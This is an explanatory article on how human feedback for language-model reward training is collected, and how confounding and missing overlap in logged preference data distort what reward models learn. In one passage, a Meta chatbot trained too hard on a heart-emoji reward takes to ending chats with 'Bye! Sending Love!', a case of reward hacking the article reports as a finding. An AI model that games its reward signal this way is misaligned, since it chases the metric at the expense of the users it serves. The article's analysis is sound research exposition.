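# Experiments and Passive Logs as Sources of Human Feedback for Language Model Training

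## How human feedback is collected and used in training

In language model training, human feedback is any judgement a person makes about a model's answer, such as a thumbs-up or a choice between two drafts. Developers rely on it because nobody can write a formula for a good answer to an open question, but most people can tell a better answer from a worse one. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), turns many such judgements into a numerical score, then trains the model to write answers that score well.

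Developers collect these judgements in two broad ways. They can log what users click while using a product, or they can run something closer to an experiment and decide in advance which people judge which answers. The records can look identical, but a developer may draw quite different conclusions from them, because what a label means depends on how that person came to judge that answer.

### One comparison, from prompt to trained model

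The basic unit of human feedback is the comparison, which consists of a prompt, two responses and a label for the response a person preferred. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's judgements of many language models. Two models were asked whether they knew who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL, an older Google model, answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the person preferred its answer. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) represents a comparison as (x, y, y′, ℓ), where x is the prompt, y and y′ are the responses, and ℓ is 1 if the person preferred y and 0 if the person preferred y′.

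This label is thin evidence because GPT-4's answer was not only correct but also much longer and more cautious, and the label doesn't show which of these qualities the rater preferred. Lambert (2026) also points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the two responses may both be wrong, in which case the label only marks the less bad one. Some interfaces let raters indicate how strongly they prefer one response. In its early work, Anthropic collected these ratings on an eight-point scale, then reduced them to a win or loss before training.

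Developers next train a reward model, a second model that scores responses. Lambert describes the standard construction: take a language model and add a small layer that converts its internal state at the end of the text into a single number, r(x, y). A formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 ties these scores to the labels:

P(y preferred to y′) = sigmoid(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

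Equal scores give a probability of one half. If y scores 1.5 and y′ scores 0.5, the gap is 1 and the formula gives y a 73% chance of winning. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the formula gave to the recorded label. If the person chose y, the penalty is 0.31. If the person chose y′, it is 1.31, and the scores change more. Over many judgements of the same pair, the gap approaches the value at which the formula's probability for y equals the share of people who chose it. If three people in four prefer y, that gap is the logarithm of 3, about 1.1.

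Liu and colleagues stress that comparisons can identify only differences in reward. Adding 10 to both scores leaves every probability unchanged, so a reward of 4 means nothing by itself. The formula also cannot distinguish a population in which everybody leans mildly towards y from one in which a quarter of the people firmly prefer y′, because both produce a gap of 1.1.

In the last stage the scores stand in for people. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) contains a plain account of it: the company gives the language model a prompt, rates the responses it writes, and updates it so that higher-rated responses become more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, so the quantity to maximise is

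average of r(x, y) − β × (divergence of the new model from the starting model)

The divergence measures how much the two models' probabilities for the possible responses differ, and β sets how heavily that difference counts. Lambert derives the exact solution, which multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by e^(r/β) and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Suppose there are only two possible responses, equally likely under the starting model, and three people in four prefer y. With β at 1, the trained model writes y 75% of the time, matching the vote. With β at 0.25, the odds become 81 to 1 and it writes y about 99% of the time, so training can turn a moderate majority into near-certainty. It can also amplify errors. With β at 0.25, an error of 0.5 in the reward gap multiplies the odds by more than seven.

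Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a reward model. Training widens the gap between the probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses, each measured relative to the starting model. DPO keeps the Bradley-Terry formula but replaces r(x, y) with β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)), where π is the probability under the model being trained and π₀ is the probability under the starting model. DPO uses the same comparisons as reward-model training, so switching to it does not correct flaws in how they were collected.

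### Five questions to ask of any dataset

Every comparison depends on five choices, each made by a person or some other process: the prompt, the pair of responses, the order in which they appear, who judges them, and whether that person gives a rating.

The order of the answers is the easiest of these to overlook and to fix. Readers may systematically prefer the answer on the left, a possibility that Kobalczyk and van der Schaar allow for in their notation. *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), in which 100 university annotators compared AI-written answers with real ones from a discussion platform, randomized the order for each item. A preference for the left then adds noise but favours neither kind of answer.

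The other decisions depend heavily on whether the rater is a user or an employee. Google's *Feedback* policy for AI Studio, its site for trying out Gemini models, covers thumbs ratings on single responses and occasional side-by-side votes. A stored vote includes the prompt, the options shown, the choice, and information such as which model wrote the response. The user writes the prompt and decides whether to give a thumbs rating. Google decides when to request a side-by-side vote and which two responses to show, but answering is voluntary. ChatGPT has a similar comparison mode. *Users as Annotators* (2025) cautions that users have neither a reward nor a duty to choose consistently.

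*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), from Meta, is the most detailed published account of training on clicks. Meta used the heart emoji that people can attach to a message from its Meta AI chatbot. About 0.1% of messages receive one. The team assembled a million examples, raised the share with hearts to 10%, and trained a reward model to predict whether a response would get a heart. Each example is a single response rather than a comparison, and a response without a heart counts as negative. Meta used this reward model alongside two others, for helpfulness and safety, which it had trained on pairwise judgements by paid experts.

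A company can also train a model without ratings. Cursor, which makes AI tools for programmers, derives reward signals from how people respond to its coding model's work. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company can ship a retrained version as often as every five hours.

Paid raters remain central. Lambert writes that professional workforces produce the datasets behind the most popular models, and that a smaller contract costs about $500,000, with data delivered in weekly batches over about six weeks. Anthropic hires workers through data-work platforms for "preference selection", according to its Claude Opus 4.8 system card, as quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' policies.

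The training summaries that companies file under the EU's AI Act show both routes in use. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, lists preference data and says the company may train on chats when users press a feedback button or otherwise give permission. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers interactions with ChatGPT and Codex, subject to opt-outs, and data created by vendors and experienced professionals. Neither company says how much of its human feedback came from each route. Anthropic used to disclose somewhat more. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what laboratories reveal, traces about 160,000 published comparisons to Anthropic's 2022 work, in which hired workers typed their own prompts, and finds no further information on prompt selection in the company's later papers.

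Nvidia's *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) divides the work differently again. Its prompts come from collections of real people's chats with AI systems, two different models supply the responses, and three to five hired annotators judge each pair independently. Leaving order aside, the arrangements compare like this:

| Collection | Prompt | Responses | Rater | Whether a rating is given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
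| Meta AI hearts | The user writes it | One, from the model in service | The same user | The user decides |
| AI Studio side-by-side votes | The user writes it | Google shows two | The same user | Google asks, the user may decline |
| Anthropic's 2022 comparisons | A hired worker writes it | The model supplies two | The same worker | The job requires it |
| Nvidia's comparisons | Researchers draw it from strangers' chats | Two different models supply one each | Three to five hired annotators | The job requires it |

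The Anthropic and Nvidia rows both describe paid work, but they differ on whether the person who asked the question also judges the answer. Lambert treats this as an open research question, which he credits to the OpenAI co-founder John Schulman. The worry is that people may reward a model for flattering them by agreeing with what they have just written. But if somebody else has to choose each reply, a conversation of several turns cannot easily continue live.

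### Four kinds of collection

Feedback collection falls into four kinds, depending on the answers to the five questions. A developer might want to know how a model should answer "How do I treat a mild burn?"

A passive log records feedback as it arises, and nobody assigns who judges which response. For example, people with burns ask for advice in their own words, read whatever the model writes, and a few of them click to rate the response. Statisticians call such records observational data.

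In randomised collection, the developer leaves at least one part of the process to chance and knows which parts those are. For example, the developer might randomly select the burn question from a pool, two responses from a larger set, which response appears on the left, and the rater who receives the pair.

A targeted intervention changes one feature of a response and keeps the rest as constant as possible. For example, the developer cuts one burn answer to half its length without dropping any advice, then asks people to choose between the two versions. A consistent preference for one version suggests that length influenced the choice, a conclusion the developer could not draw from the label on the South African question.

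Active selection means choosing which labels to buy. If the reward model already gives one answer about burns a 99% chance of beating another, a further vote on that pair will probably add little. The developer instead buys labels that should be more informative, such as one for a pair at 50%. Active selection alone does not make a collection randomised, since a fixed rule can choose every comparison.

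Real datasets mix experiments and passive logs. When AI Studio shows a user two responses, the prompt comes from the user's own situation. If the responses are chosen at random, that part of the record is experimental, while the rest is still a log. The Community Alignment dataset, described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), switches from one kind to the other partway through. Its 3,603 annotators in five countries first judged responses to prompts the researchers specified, then wrote their own prompts and judged the results. Differences between two annotators on the specified prompts reflect what they think of the same questions, but differences on their own prompts may reflect only that they asked about different things.

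Meta's work combines experiment and observation in another way. To test the new training, Han and colleagues randomly assigned users to one of three versions of the chatbot, and the version trained with the heaviest weight on hearts received 28% more of them than the baseline. Users still wrote every prompt and chose when to click. Because the versions were assigned at random, the 28% increase is an effect of the version, whether or not hearts are a good measure of quality. Asking whether a dataset is observational or experimental is therefore usually too coarse, and it helps to ask separately about each of the five decisions.

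### The labels nobody gave

Statisticians use the term *potential outcomes* to describe what any of these collections leaves out. In medicine, a patient has one potential outcome with a drug and another without it, and the doctor observes only one of the two. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar apply the idea to comparisons. For every possible prompt x and pair of responses y and y′, each person has a label they would give, written L(x; y, y′), but the dataset contains only the label for the pair that the person actually judged.

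Most of the potential labels are missing. Ten candidate answers to the burn question make 45 possible pairs, so a thousand readers have 45,000 potential labels between them. If each reader judges one pair, the developer sees 1,000 labels, and nobody can recover any particular reader's other 44. The developer can still estimate the average label for each pair if the pairs were assigned at random, because the 22 or so readers who judged each pair are then a fair but small sample of the thousand. If the readers' own questions and habits determined what they saw, the people who judged a pair may differ in taste from those who did not, which is the problem of confounding.

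The gaps matter in training because training changes what the model writes. They might be tolerable if a company only wanted to describe how its current users react to its current model. Suppose people judged answers about burns that were 50 to 150 words long and tended to favour the longer ones. A reward model that extends this trend in a straight line will give a 600-word answer a very high score. Training adjusts the language model to score higher, so its answers drift towards 600 words. The preference between 600 words and 150 is a potential label that nobody in the data gave.

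*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) examines why the reward model's scores keep rising during training while quality, as people judge it, stalls or declines. The reward model learns from the starting model's responses, but the language model's responses resemble those less and less as training proceeds. More labels of the same kind do not always fix this, because unless the reward model can reproduce human judgement exactly, the scores that best fit the starting model's responses are generally not the ones that best fit later responses, even with unlimited data.

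How soon a reward model built from a log becomes unreliable seems to depend on how strongly training optimizes for its score. Han and colleagues first tested their model, which predicts whether users will react with a heart, on ten versions of Meta's chatbot that had not been trained to earn hearts. Each version's average score on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts had a 0.95 correlation with its rate of hearts in live tests, which is good evidence that such a reward model can carry over to somewhat different models. But when they trained a chatbot too strongly to raise the score, it began to end conversations with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

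Developers commonly keep collecting labels on the current model's outputs. Lambert describes a widespread belief that comparisons work best when the responses come from the model in training or a close relative, and cites Meta's Llama 2, whose developers collected preference data in 14 stages. Cursor takes this further with a five-hour cycle, because Jackson and colleagues want nearly all their data to come from the version they are about to update. Fresh labels reduce how far a reward model has to extrapolate, but they don't change the other decisions about feedback. At Cursor, for example, the person who sets the task is still the person whose reaction becomes the reward.

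## Confounding when users judge answers to their own questions

When people write a prompt and then judge the answer, whatever led them to ask may also shape what they like. Statisticians call such a common cause a confounder. Because users choose their own questions, a developer who sees one style of answer winning in a log of these judgments cannot tell whether users in general prefer it or only the people who ask that sort of question. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem. If a company sends its harder queries to its larger model, that model can get worse ratings even if it would do better on any given query.

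### What must hold before a label rate has a causal meaning

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar want to know the average potential label, E[L(x; y, y′)], which is the share of all users who would choose y over y′ if everyone judged that pair for prompt x. A log gives only the share among the people who did judge it, E[L | X = x, Y = y, Y′ = y′]. The two shares are equal if three assumptions hold.

Consistency means that the recorded label is the one the person would give to that exact prompt and pair of answers. It fails if, for example, the interface cuts off the end of one answer, because the person then judges a different text from the one recorded.

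Unconfoundedness means that the labels people would give are statistically independent of the comparisons they receive, or L(x; y, y′) ⊥ (X, Y, Y′). It depends on who judges each text, so a developer cannot ensure it by taking more care over the texts.

Positivity means that every combination of a prompt and a pair of responses has some chance of appearing in the data, which is a demanding assumption for free text.

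The proof takes one line:

E[L(x; y, y′)] = E[L(x; y, y′) | X = x, Y = y, Y′ = y′] = E[L | X = x, Y = y, Y′ = y′]

The first step replaces all users with the users who judged this pair. Unconfoundedness allows this because those users have the same tastes, on average, as everyone else, and positivity guarantees that such users exist. The second step replaces the potential label with the recorded one, which consistency allows.

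If the assumptions hold, the data identify the causal quantity, meaning that only one value is compatible with the data. If they fail, collecting more of the same data does not help. Frauen and colleagues give the example of an automated judge that favours long responses, where extra judgements make the estimate more precise but do not correct it.

The result carries over only to differences between rewards. The Bradley-Terry formula converts the share p who choose y into a reward gap of log(p / (1 − p)), and adding the same constant to both rewards leaves that gap unchanged. The constant can differ from prompt to prompt. A developer could add 5 to the reward of every answer about burns and subtract 3 from every answer about tax, and the formula would fit the labels equally well. A higher average reward on burns than on tax is therefore no evidence that users are happier with the answers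 about burns.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that their assumptions are sufficient but not strictly necessary. For instance, data from several different settings can sometimes identify the answer under weaker conditions. If the developer has recorded some user characteristic C, unconfoundedness and positivity need to hold only among users with the same value of C. The developer then estimates a separate preference for each of these groups.

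### Experts, novices and medical jargon

In the paper's medical example, experts ask more niche questions than other people, the model answers them in technical language, and experts tend to like technical language. Expertise therefore influences both the comparison a person sees and the label they give.

Some invented numbers give a sense of the size of the effect. Suppose experts choose a jargon-heavy answer over a plain one 80% of the time, whatever the question, and novices choose it 30% of the time. The two groups are equal in size, but experts write 90% of the niche prompts. Users judge the answers to their own prompts, so experts also supply 90% of the labels on niche prompts, and jargon's share of the wins there is

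0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 30% = 75%

If the developer instead gave the niche prompts to raters picked at random from the same users, half the raters would be novices, and the share would be

0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 30% = 55%

Every label behind both figures is an honest one, and no number of extra clicks would move the first figure towards the second.

Training then widens the difference. If β is 0.25 and the two styles start out equally likely, a model trained on the log would use jargon in about 99% of its answers to niche questions, compared with about 69% for a model trained on the randomised labels.

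The log also makes the preference for jargon appear to depend on the question, although nobody's taste does in the example. If half of all prompts are niche and everyone writes the same number, experts write only 10% of the everyday prompts, and jargon wins only 35% of the comparisons on those prompts. A reward model fitted to these labels would favour jargon for niche questions and plain language for everyday ones.

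This sort of confounding requires that different people ask different things and also like different answers. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) found some evidence for both in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. They recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who wrote their own prompts and rated the replies of 21 models. The researchers sorted the prompts into 22 topics and tested whether gender, age, birth region, ethnicity and religion predicted which topics people raised. About 11% of these relationships were statistically significant, compared with the roughly 1% expected by chance. Older people asked more about elections and travel than younger people, and people from every other region asked less about abortion than Americans did.

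People also differed in which answers they preferred, even when they had asked the same thing. The clearest case is a cluster of prompts in which seven religious and seven irreligious participants asked whether God exists.

These links look fairly weak. The team found that 84% of small clusters of similar prompts had at least as diverse a set of authors as random sampling would produce. But gender and age are poor proxies for what a person is trying to do. A doctor and a patient of the same age, sex and nationality may well ask different questions and want different answers, and the team did not test that kind of expertise.

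Randomly assigning raters would remove the confounding in the jargon example, but experts and novices would still disagree. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies this separate problem in terms of "hidden context", meaning anything that affects a label but is not given to the reward model, such as the rater's identity. In the paper's model, hidden context is independent of the texts being compared, so the label rates are unbiased averages over the population.

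Training on a fair average of users' votes can still serve some people badly. In one hypothetical example, a college-admissions chatbot has mostly well-off customers, who would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid scheme for low-income students. Training on their votes makes the chatbot mention the grants less, which slightly pleases the majority and badly hurts the students who need the money. Showing the same answers to randomly chosen customers would not change that outcome.

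### If experts go on asking the niche questions

If experts also write 90% of the niche prompts after release, then 75% of the people reading those answers will prefer jargon, not 55%. In that case, the log gives the developer the right forecast, and paying for randomly assigned raters would have produced a worse one.

A prompt can even provide much of the benefit of a user profile. Using a profile to give experts jargon and novices plain language would suit 79% of the people asking niche questions, only four points more than giving everyone jargon. If experts wrote just half of the niche prompts, the same tailoring would suit 75%, compared with 55% for giving everyone jargon.

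*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that fits this reasoning. The researchers trained one model on everyone's pooled PRISM ratings and another that also learned an adjustment for each person. They then brought back 530 of the original participants for a blind comparison. After the first reply, participants chose the tailored model in 31.8% of trials, the pooled model in 28.5%, and the Llama model that both started from in 22.0%. By the end of the conversations, participants ranked neither trained model first significantly more often than the other. On a 100-point scale, the tailored model led by about 1.5 points.

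One explanation the team offers is that preferences divide loosely by what people ask, so pooled training can learn what suits each kind of prompt. Another possible explanation is that training mostly taught the models things that nearly everybody rewards. Both trained models wrote longer answers than the original model, and the pooled model's lead shrank considerably once the team adjusted for length. The test was also favorable to the developer's reply, because the people judging the models had supplied the training data and three of the four conversation tasks repeated the original instructions.

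The reply fails when the link between questions and readers changes. In the jargon example, readers who want jargon are no longer a majority once experts write fewer than 40% of the niche prompts. Suppose the company opens its medical assistant to patients, and novices then write 90% of the niche prompts. Only 35% of readers now want jargon, but a model trained on the old log still gives it to almost everyone.

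The population of language model users has changed substantially. Among returning PRISM participants, daily use rose from 5.3% in 2023 to 32.3% in 2025, and the share who had never used a language model fell from 19.4% to 2.1%. Their stated preferences changed much less. When shown what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. If this pattern is general, a log can become outdated because different people are asking the questions, even if nobody's preferences have changed.

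The choice of judges also affects people who aren't judges. In an analysis of the original PRISM ratings, Kirk and colleagues let groups of 100 people choose one model for everyone. When they drew the group only from American men, the chosen model tended to suit the US population less well than when they drew the group from the whole US sample.

The same users can start writing different prompts. When a new disease is in the news, novices start asking about antibodies and viral loads. Their questions now resemble those that experts used to ask, so the reward model will score jargon highly for readers who don't want it.

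Users can also differ in what they want from an answer. People who test a model for safety write dangerous-sounding requests and reward refusals. A nurse who asks what dose of a drug is lethal may want a direct answer to avoid giving a patient that much. A log filled by the testers contains many prompts like the nurse's, but its labels reflect the testers' objective.

Confounding does no harm if either link is missing. If experts and novices both chose jargon 60% of the time, it would not matter who wrote which prompts. Confounding also does little harm if the developer records the relevant characteristic, has enough labels from each group on each sort of prompt, and can tell after release which group a user belongs to. These conditions are hard to meet. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested what happens when each group's labels cover only one sort of prompt.

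### Two objectives in one dataset

Their experiment uses HH-RLHF, a dataset of comparisons that Anthropic published in 2022. In one part of the dataset, workers mostly made ordinary requests and chose the more helpful answer. In the other, workers tried to provoke harmful behaviour and chose the more harmful answer, which the dataset labels as rejected. The workers' objective therefore determined both the type of prompt they wrote and how they judged the answers, much as expertise does in the jargon example.

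Siththaranjan and colleagues had already noticed that reward models trained on the two parts together could detect the type of prompt, and scored answers to provocative prompts on harmlessness and answers to ordinary prompts on helpfulness. To break this link, they had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, relabel a random half of the data according to the opposite objective, so that some ordinary prompts had labels for harmlessness and some provocative prompts had labels for helpfulness. When GPT-3.5 judged by the same objective as the human workers, it agreed with them 63% of the time, about as often as Anthropic's researchers had.

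Because both kinds of label were available, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar could control the strength of the confounding. They built six training sets of 30,000 comparisons, each with equal numbers of labels for the two objectives. The share of examples whose prompt type matched the objective ranged from 0.5 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1. At 0.5, the prompt type does not help predict the objective, while at 1.0 the confounding is complete, as in Anthropic's original data.

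On each set they trained three kinds of reward model. All three received the objective along with the text, which an existing language model, Llama-3-8B, had converted into numerical summaries.

- The base model takes the text summary and the objective together as its input and produces a score.
- The multihead model first converts the text into a shared internal representation, then passes it to one of two separate scoring components, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness.
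- The adversarial model adds a classifier that predicts the objective from the shared representation. Training adjusts the representation to make that prediction fail, while keeping whatever helps to predict preferences. The aim is to strip out information that merely gives away the type of prompt.

The researchers trained each model five times from different random starting points and tested it on comparisons it had not seen. The table gives the percentage of labels that the models predicted correctly. Guessing would score 50%.

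| Share of matched training examples | Base, mismatched cases | Multihead, mismatched cases | Adversarial, mismatched cases | Adversarial, matched cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 54.9 | 53.8 | 53.5 | 68.4 |
| 0.9 | 55.9 | 56.3 | 58.9 | 68.4 |
| 0.7 | 58.4 | 60.6 | 62.3 | 67.6 |
| 0.5 | 60.0 | 62.9 | 63.7 | 66.3 |

When the data were fully confounded (1.0), all three models scored below 55% on mismatched cases, and the adversarial model, which had the most elaborate architecture, did worst. The theory would predict this. The helpfulness component had trained only on ordinary requests and the harmlessness component only on provocations, so the data had no examples of either standard applied to the other type of prompt.

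A small share of mismatched examples helped the adversarial model, which was designed to use them, by a large margin. Its score rose by 5.4 points when 3,000 of the 30,000 examples were mismatched rather than none, and by another 4.8 points when 12,000 more were. The base model gained only one point from the first 3,000, so architecture does matter once the data contain some mismatched cases.

The column for matched cases supports the developer's reply. On these cases, the adversarial model scored about two points lower with fully mixed data than with fully confounded data. If users keep pairing prompts and objectives as they did in the log, the confounded data are slightly better, probably because all 30,000 confounded examples are relevant, compared with 15,000 of the mixed ones.

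The study's main weakness is its synthetic labels. GPT-3.5 labeled the mismatched cases in both training and testing, while the matched cases kept their human labels. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning how GPT-3.5 judges, and the experiment cannot separate this from the benefit of breaking the link. The noise in these labels also limits how high any model could score. The failure at 1.0 is easier to trust than the exact size of the recovery, because the theory independently predicts the failure.

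The study also made the task easier for the models by stating the objective in each example. Logs from real products usually lack this information, and without it a developer cannot build separate components for separate objectives or train a classifier to detect them. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar acknowledge this and suggest asking users why they preferred an answer, or inferring their aims from demographics and past conversations. Asking seems more promising to me, though my only evidence is that demographics were weak predictors of people's topics in PRISM.

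Frauen and colleagues describe unobserved confounding as a problem that research has yet to solve. More observation will not always solve it. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) prove for a simplified setting that a user's choices alone are never enough to distinguish a fixed bias from different circumstances.

### Confounding by time

A confounder can be something other than a characteristic of the user, such as the day of the week. *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data* (Loghmani, 2025) examines this effect on Academia Stack Exchange, where people ask questions about academic life and readers vote on the answers. Answers posted on Mondays have higher average scores than answers posted on Fridays. Question scores and view counts follow a similar weekly pattern, so heavier traffic early in the week seems a more likely cause than better writing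 on Mondays.

To test whether training would pick up this pattern, Loghmani added the words "Happy Monday!" to the start of every answer posted on a Monday. The phrase has no bearing on how good an answer is, but the weekday now affected both the text and the votes. Loghmani then formed 11,886 pairs of answers to the same question and treated the higher-scoring answer in each pair as the preferred one. In 1,845 pairs, exactly one answer came from a Monday, and that answer won 958 times (52%). This is a lead small enough that fair coin flips would produce one at least as large about one time in ten.

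Loghmani then trained a small language model of 360 million parameters and counted how often the word "Happy" appeared in its answers to 3,000 new questions. Before training, the word appeared in 1.1% of answers. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, raised this to 13.7%, close to the proportion of answers that contained the phrase. Direct preference optimisation on the pairs raised it further to 21.2%.

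An increase of this size is plausible given how DPO works. If the phrase alone accounts for the 52% win rate, it adds log(958/887), or about 0.077, to the reward. With β at 0.1, as in the experiment, the exact solution multiplies the odds of an answer with the phrase by e^0.77, or about 2.2. Starting from 13.7%, that gives roughly 25%, a little above the trained model's rate. This check is rough, because Monday answers may differ from others in ways besides the phrase, but it shows how a barely detectable difference in the votes can noticeably change how often a model uses a phrase.

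Because the marker was artificial, the experiment demonstrates the mechanism but not how common it is in real logs. In a more natural example from Loghmani, Airbnb listings with "affordable" in the title may get more bookings because they are cheaper, and a model trained on those bookings might then use the word for a luxury riverside property. Airbnb knows the price of every listing, so an analyst can try to remove the influence of price, but a chatbot company rarely has a record of why somebody asked a question.

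## Comparisons that the data rarely or never contain

A developer can remove confounding altogether by giving every prompt and pair of answers to a rater picked at random. The labels are then fair averages of what people think about the answers they saw. But the data may still include no answer that is both concise and complete, so raters can't compare such an answer with others. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar use this example because complete answers often need some elaboration, so a model rarely writes short ones.

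This dataset lacks overlap, also called positivity, because one combination never appears. This problem differs from confounding, which comes from how people and answers are paired. Overlap can be missing simply because of which answers were available, and its absence can ruin an inference even when the pairing is random.

Some invented numbers show how. Every answer in the data is either long and complete or short and incomplete, and the long, complete ones win 70% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula that is a reward gap of about 0.85. If the values of completeness and brevity simply add up, the following explanations all fit:

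| Value of completeness | Value of brevity | Long and complete beats short and incomplete | Short and complete beats long and complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0 | 70% | 50% |
| 1.85 | 1 | 70% | 73% |
| 0 | −0.85 | 70% | 30% |

The three rows differ only in the last column, which shows a comparison that the data do not contain. A million more labels of the same kind would therefore fit all three rows equally well.

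The developer should train the model towards short, complete answers if the second row is true, and away from them if the third row is true.

### How rare is too rare

D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates*, give the standard definition of overlap for a treatment with two values. Here the treatment could be brevity, with T = 1 for a concise answer and T = 0 for a long one, and X would be everything else recorded about the answer and its prompt. The propensity e(X) is the probability that T = 1 given X. Overlap requires 0 < e(X) < 1. Strict overlap is stronger and requires η ≤ e(X) ≤ 1 − η for some margin η > 0.

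The margin matters because the propensity appears in the denominator of the lowest variance that a broad class of estimators can reach. If the labels are equally noisy for both kinds of answer and brevity has the same effect everywhere, that variance is proportional to

1 / e(X) + 1 / (1 − e(X)), averaged over X

The number of labels a developer needs to compare concise answers with otherwise similar longer ones at a given precision is roughly proportional to 1/p + 1/(1 − p), where p is the share of answers that are concise. This sum is 4 when half the answers are concise and about 101 when one in a hundred is, so the second case requires about 25 times as many labels.

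D'Amour and colleagues also describe a drawback of trying to fix confounding by recording more. In the earlier example of experts and medical jargon, the developer could record each user's expertise, then their speciality, employer and past questions. Each addition makes a hidden confounder less likely, but it also makes it easier to predict exactly which questions a person asks, until some kinds of user never ask some kinds of question. The paper proves that under strict overlap no classifier can predict the treatment with accuracy above 1 − η, which gives developers a quick check. If a classifier correctly guesses from the rest of the record whether an answer is concise 99% of the time, the margin η is at most 1%.

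### From exact wording to features

For text, exact overlap is unattainable in practice. A vocabulary of just 1,000 words allows 10^60 possible twenty-word answers, and the assumption covers every pair of them under every prompt. A language model that samples freely gives almost any text some minute probability, so the assumption may hold in theory, but no dataset could contain more than a tiny fraction of these combinations.

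Another difficulty arises when the developer wants the effect of a single attribute, such as politeness, because polite and rude messages differ in other ways too. Adjusting for the whole text would account for those differences, but it leaves no polite and rude messages with the same wording to compare. As Gui and Veitch (2022) point out in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, the text itself determines whether a message is polite, so the probability of politeness given the full wording is always 0 or 1.

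One remedy is to discard some of the information in the text. Researchers train a language model to predict each message's expected outcome if it is polite and if it is rude, then adjust only for those two predictions. The predictions keep the information about topic or writing level that is relevant to the outcome and drop the words that only reveal politeness, so polite and rude messages can have the same values. This works when the lack of overlap is only apparent. It doesn't help if everyone who writes about refunds is rude, because the data then contain no polite messages about refunds to compare.

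Kobalczyk and van der Schaar take a similar route for comparisons, with two assumptions. Latent sufficiency means that a limited set of features determines the reward. Some describe the prompt, such as its topic or the type of task, and others describe the response in light of the prompt, such as its correctness, length or tone. Responses with the same features then earn the same reward, whatever their wording. Latent overlap means that every combination of these features has some chance of appearing. If both hold, along with consistency and unconfoundedness, then

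E[L(x; y, y′)] = E[L | a, b, b′]

where a stands for the features of the prompt, and b and b′ for those of the two responses. In other words, the developer can predict the vote on a pair that nobody has judged by averaging the votes on pairs with the same features. The prompt's features have to stay in the formula because they can change what the others are worth. People may want a summary to be more concise than a short story, for instance.

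Describing responses by a few features leaves far fewer combinations to cover. With two kinds of prompt and four yes-or-no features per response, there are 2 × 16 × 16 = 512 combinations, so 15,000 comparisons would supply an average of about 29 for each. But with 20 such features, there are about two trillion combinations. The tension that D'Amour and colleagues describe applies here too. Leaving out a feature that people care about breaks sufficiency, while each added feature makes overlap harder to achieve.

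Developers also don't have a list of the features that matter. A reward model has to learn them from the data, and it may learn to reward a feature, such as length, that merely accompanies the one people care about.

### When two good qualities arrive together

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar measured what happens when overlap is thin but not absent. They used UltraFeedback, a public dataset of responses from various language models. GPT-4 had scored the responses from 0 to 5 on several qualities, including truthfulness and how well they followed instructions. The researchers then invented a rater with known tastes:

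reward = ¼ × truthfulness + ¾ × instruction-following

This rater always picks the response with the higher reward and picks at random when they tie. The reward models in the experiment received the texts and the picks but never the scores.

The researchers built four training sets of 15,000 comparisons each. The sets differed in how strongly the gap in truthfulness between the two responses correlated with the gap in instruction-following. At a correlation of 0.9, the more truthful response nearly always follows instructions better as well. The researchers tested each model on new comparisons of the kind it had trained on, and on comparisons in which one response is more truthful and the other follows instructions better.

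| Correlation in training | Expected share of training pairs where the features disagree | Accuracy on familiar pairs | Accuracy on disagreeing pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 30% | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 14% | 67.6% | 57.8% |

From the top row to the bottom, accuracy falls by 1.7 points on familiar pairs and by 6.7 points on disagreeing pairs. The larger drop is nearly half of the models' original advantage over guessing, and a developer who tested only on familiar pairs would miss it.

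Only disagreeing pairs, in which each response is better on one of the two qualities, reveal how the rater weighs those qualities. Suppose response A scores 5 for truthfulness and 2 for instruction-following, while B scores 2 and 4. If the rater's true weights are 0.25 for truthfulness and 0.75 for instruction-following, A totals 2.75 and B totals 3.5, so the rater prefers B. With equal weights, A would win by 3.5 to 3, so the label rules out equal weights. If A were better on both qualities, it would win under any positive weights, and the model would learn nothing about the weights from the label.

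The second column of the table comes from a formula that Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give for gaps that follow a bell curve:

share of disagreeing pairs = 1/2 − arcsin(correlation) / π

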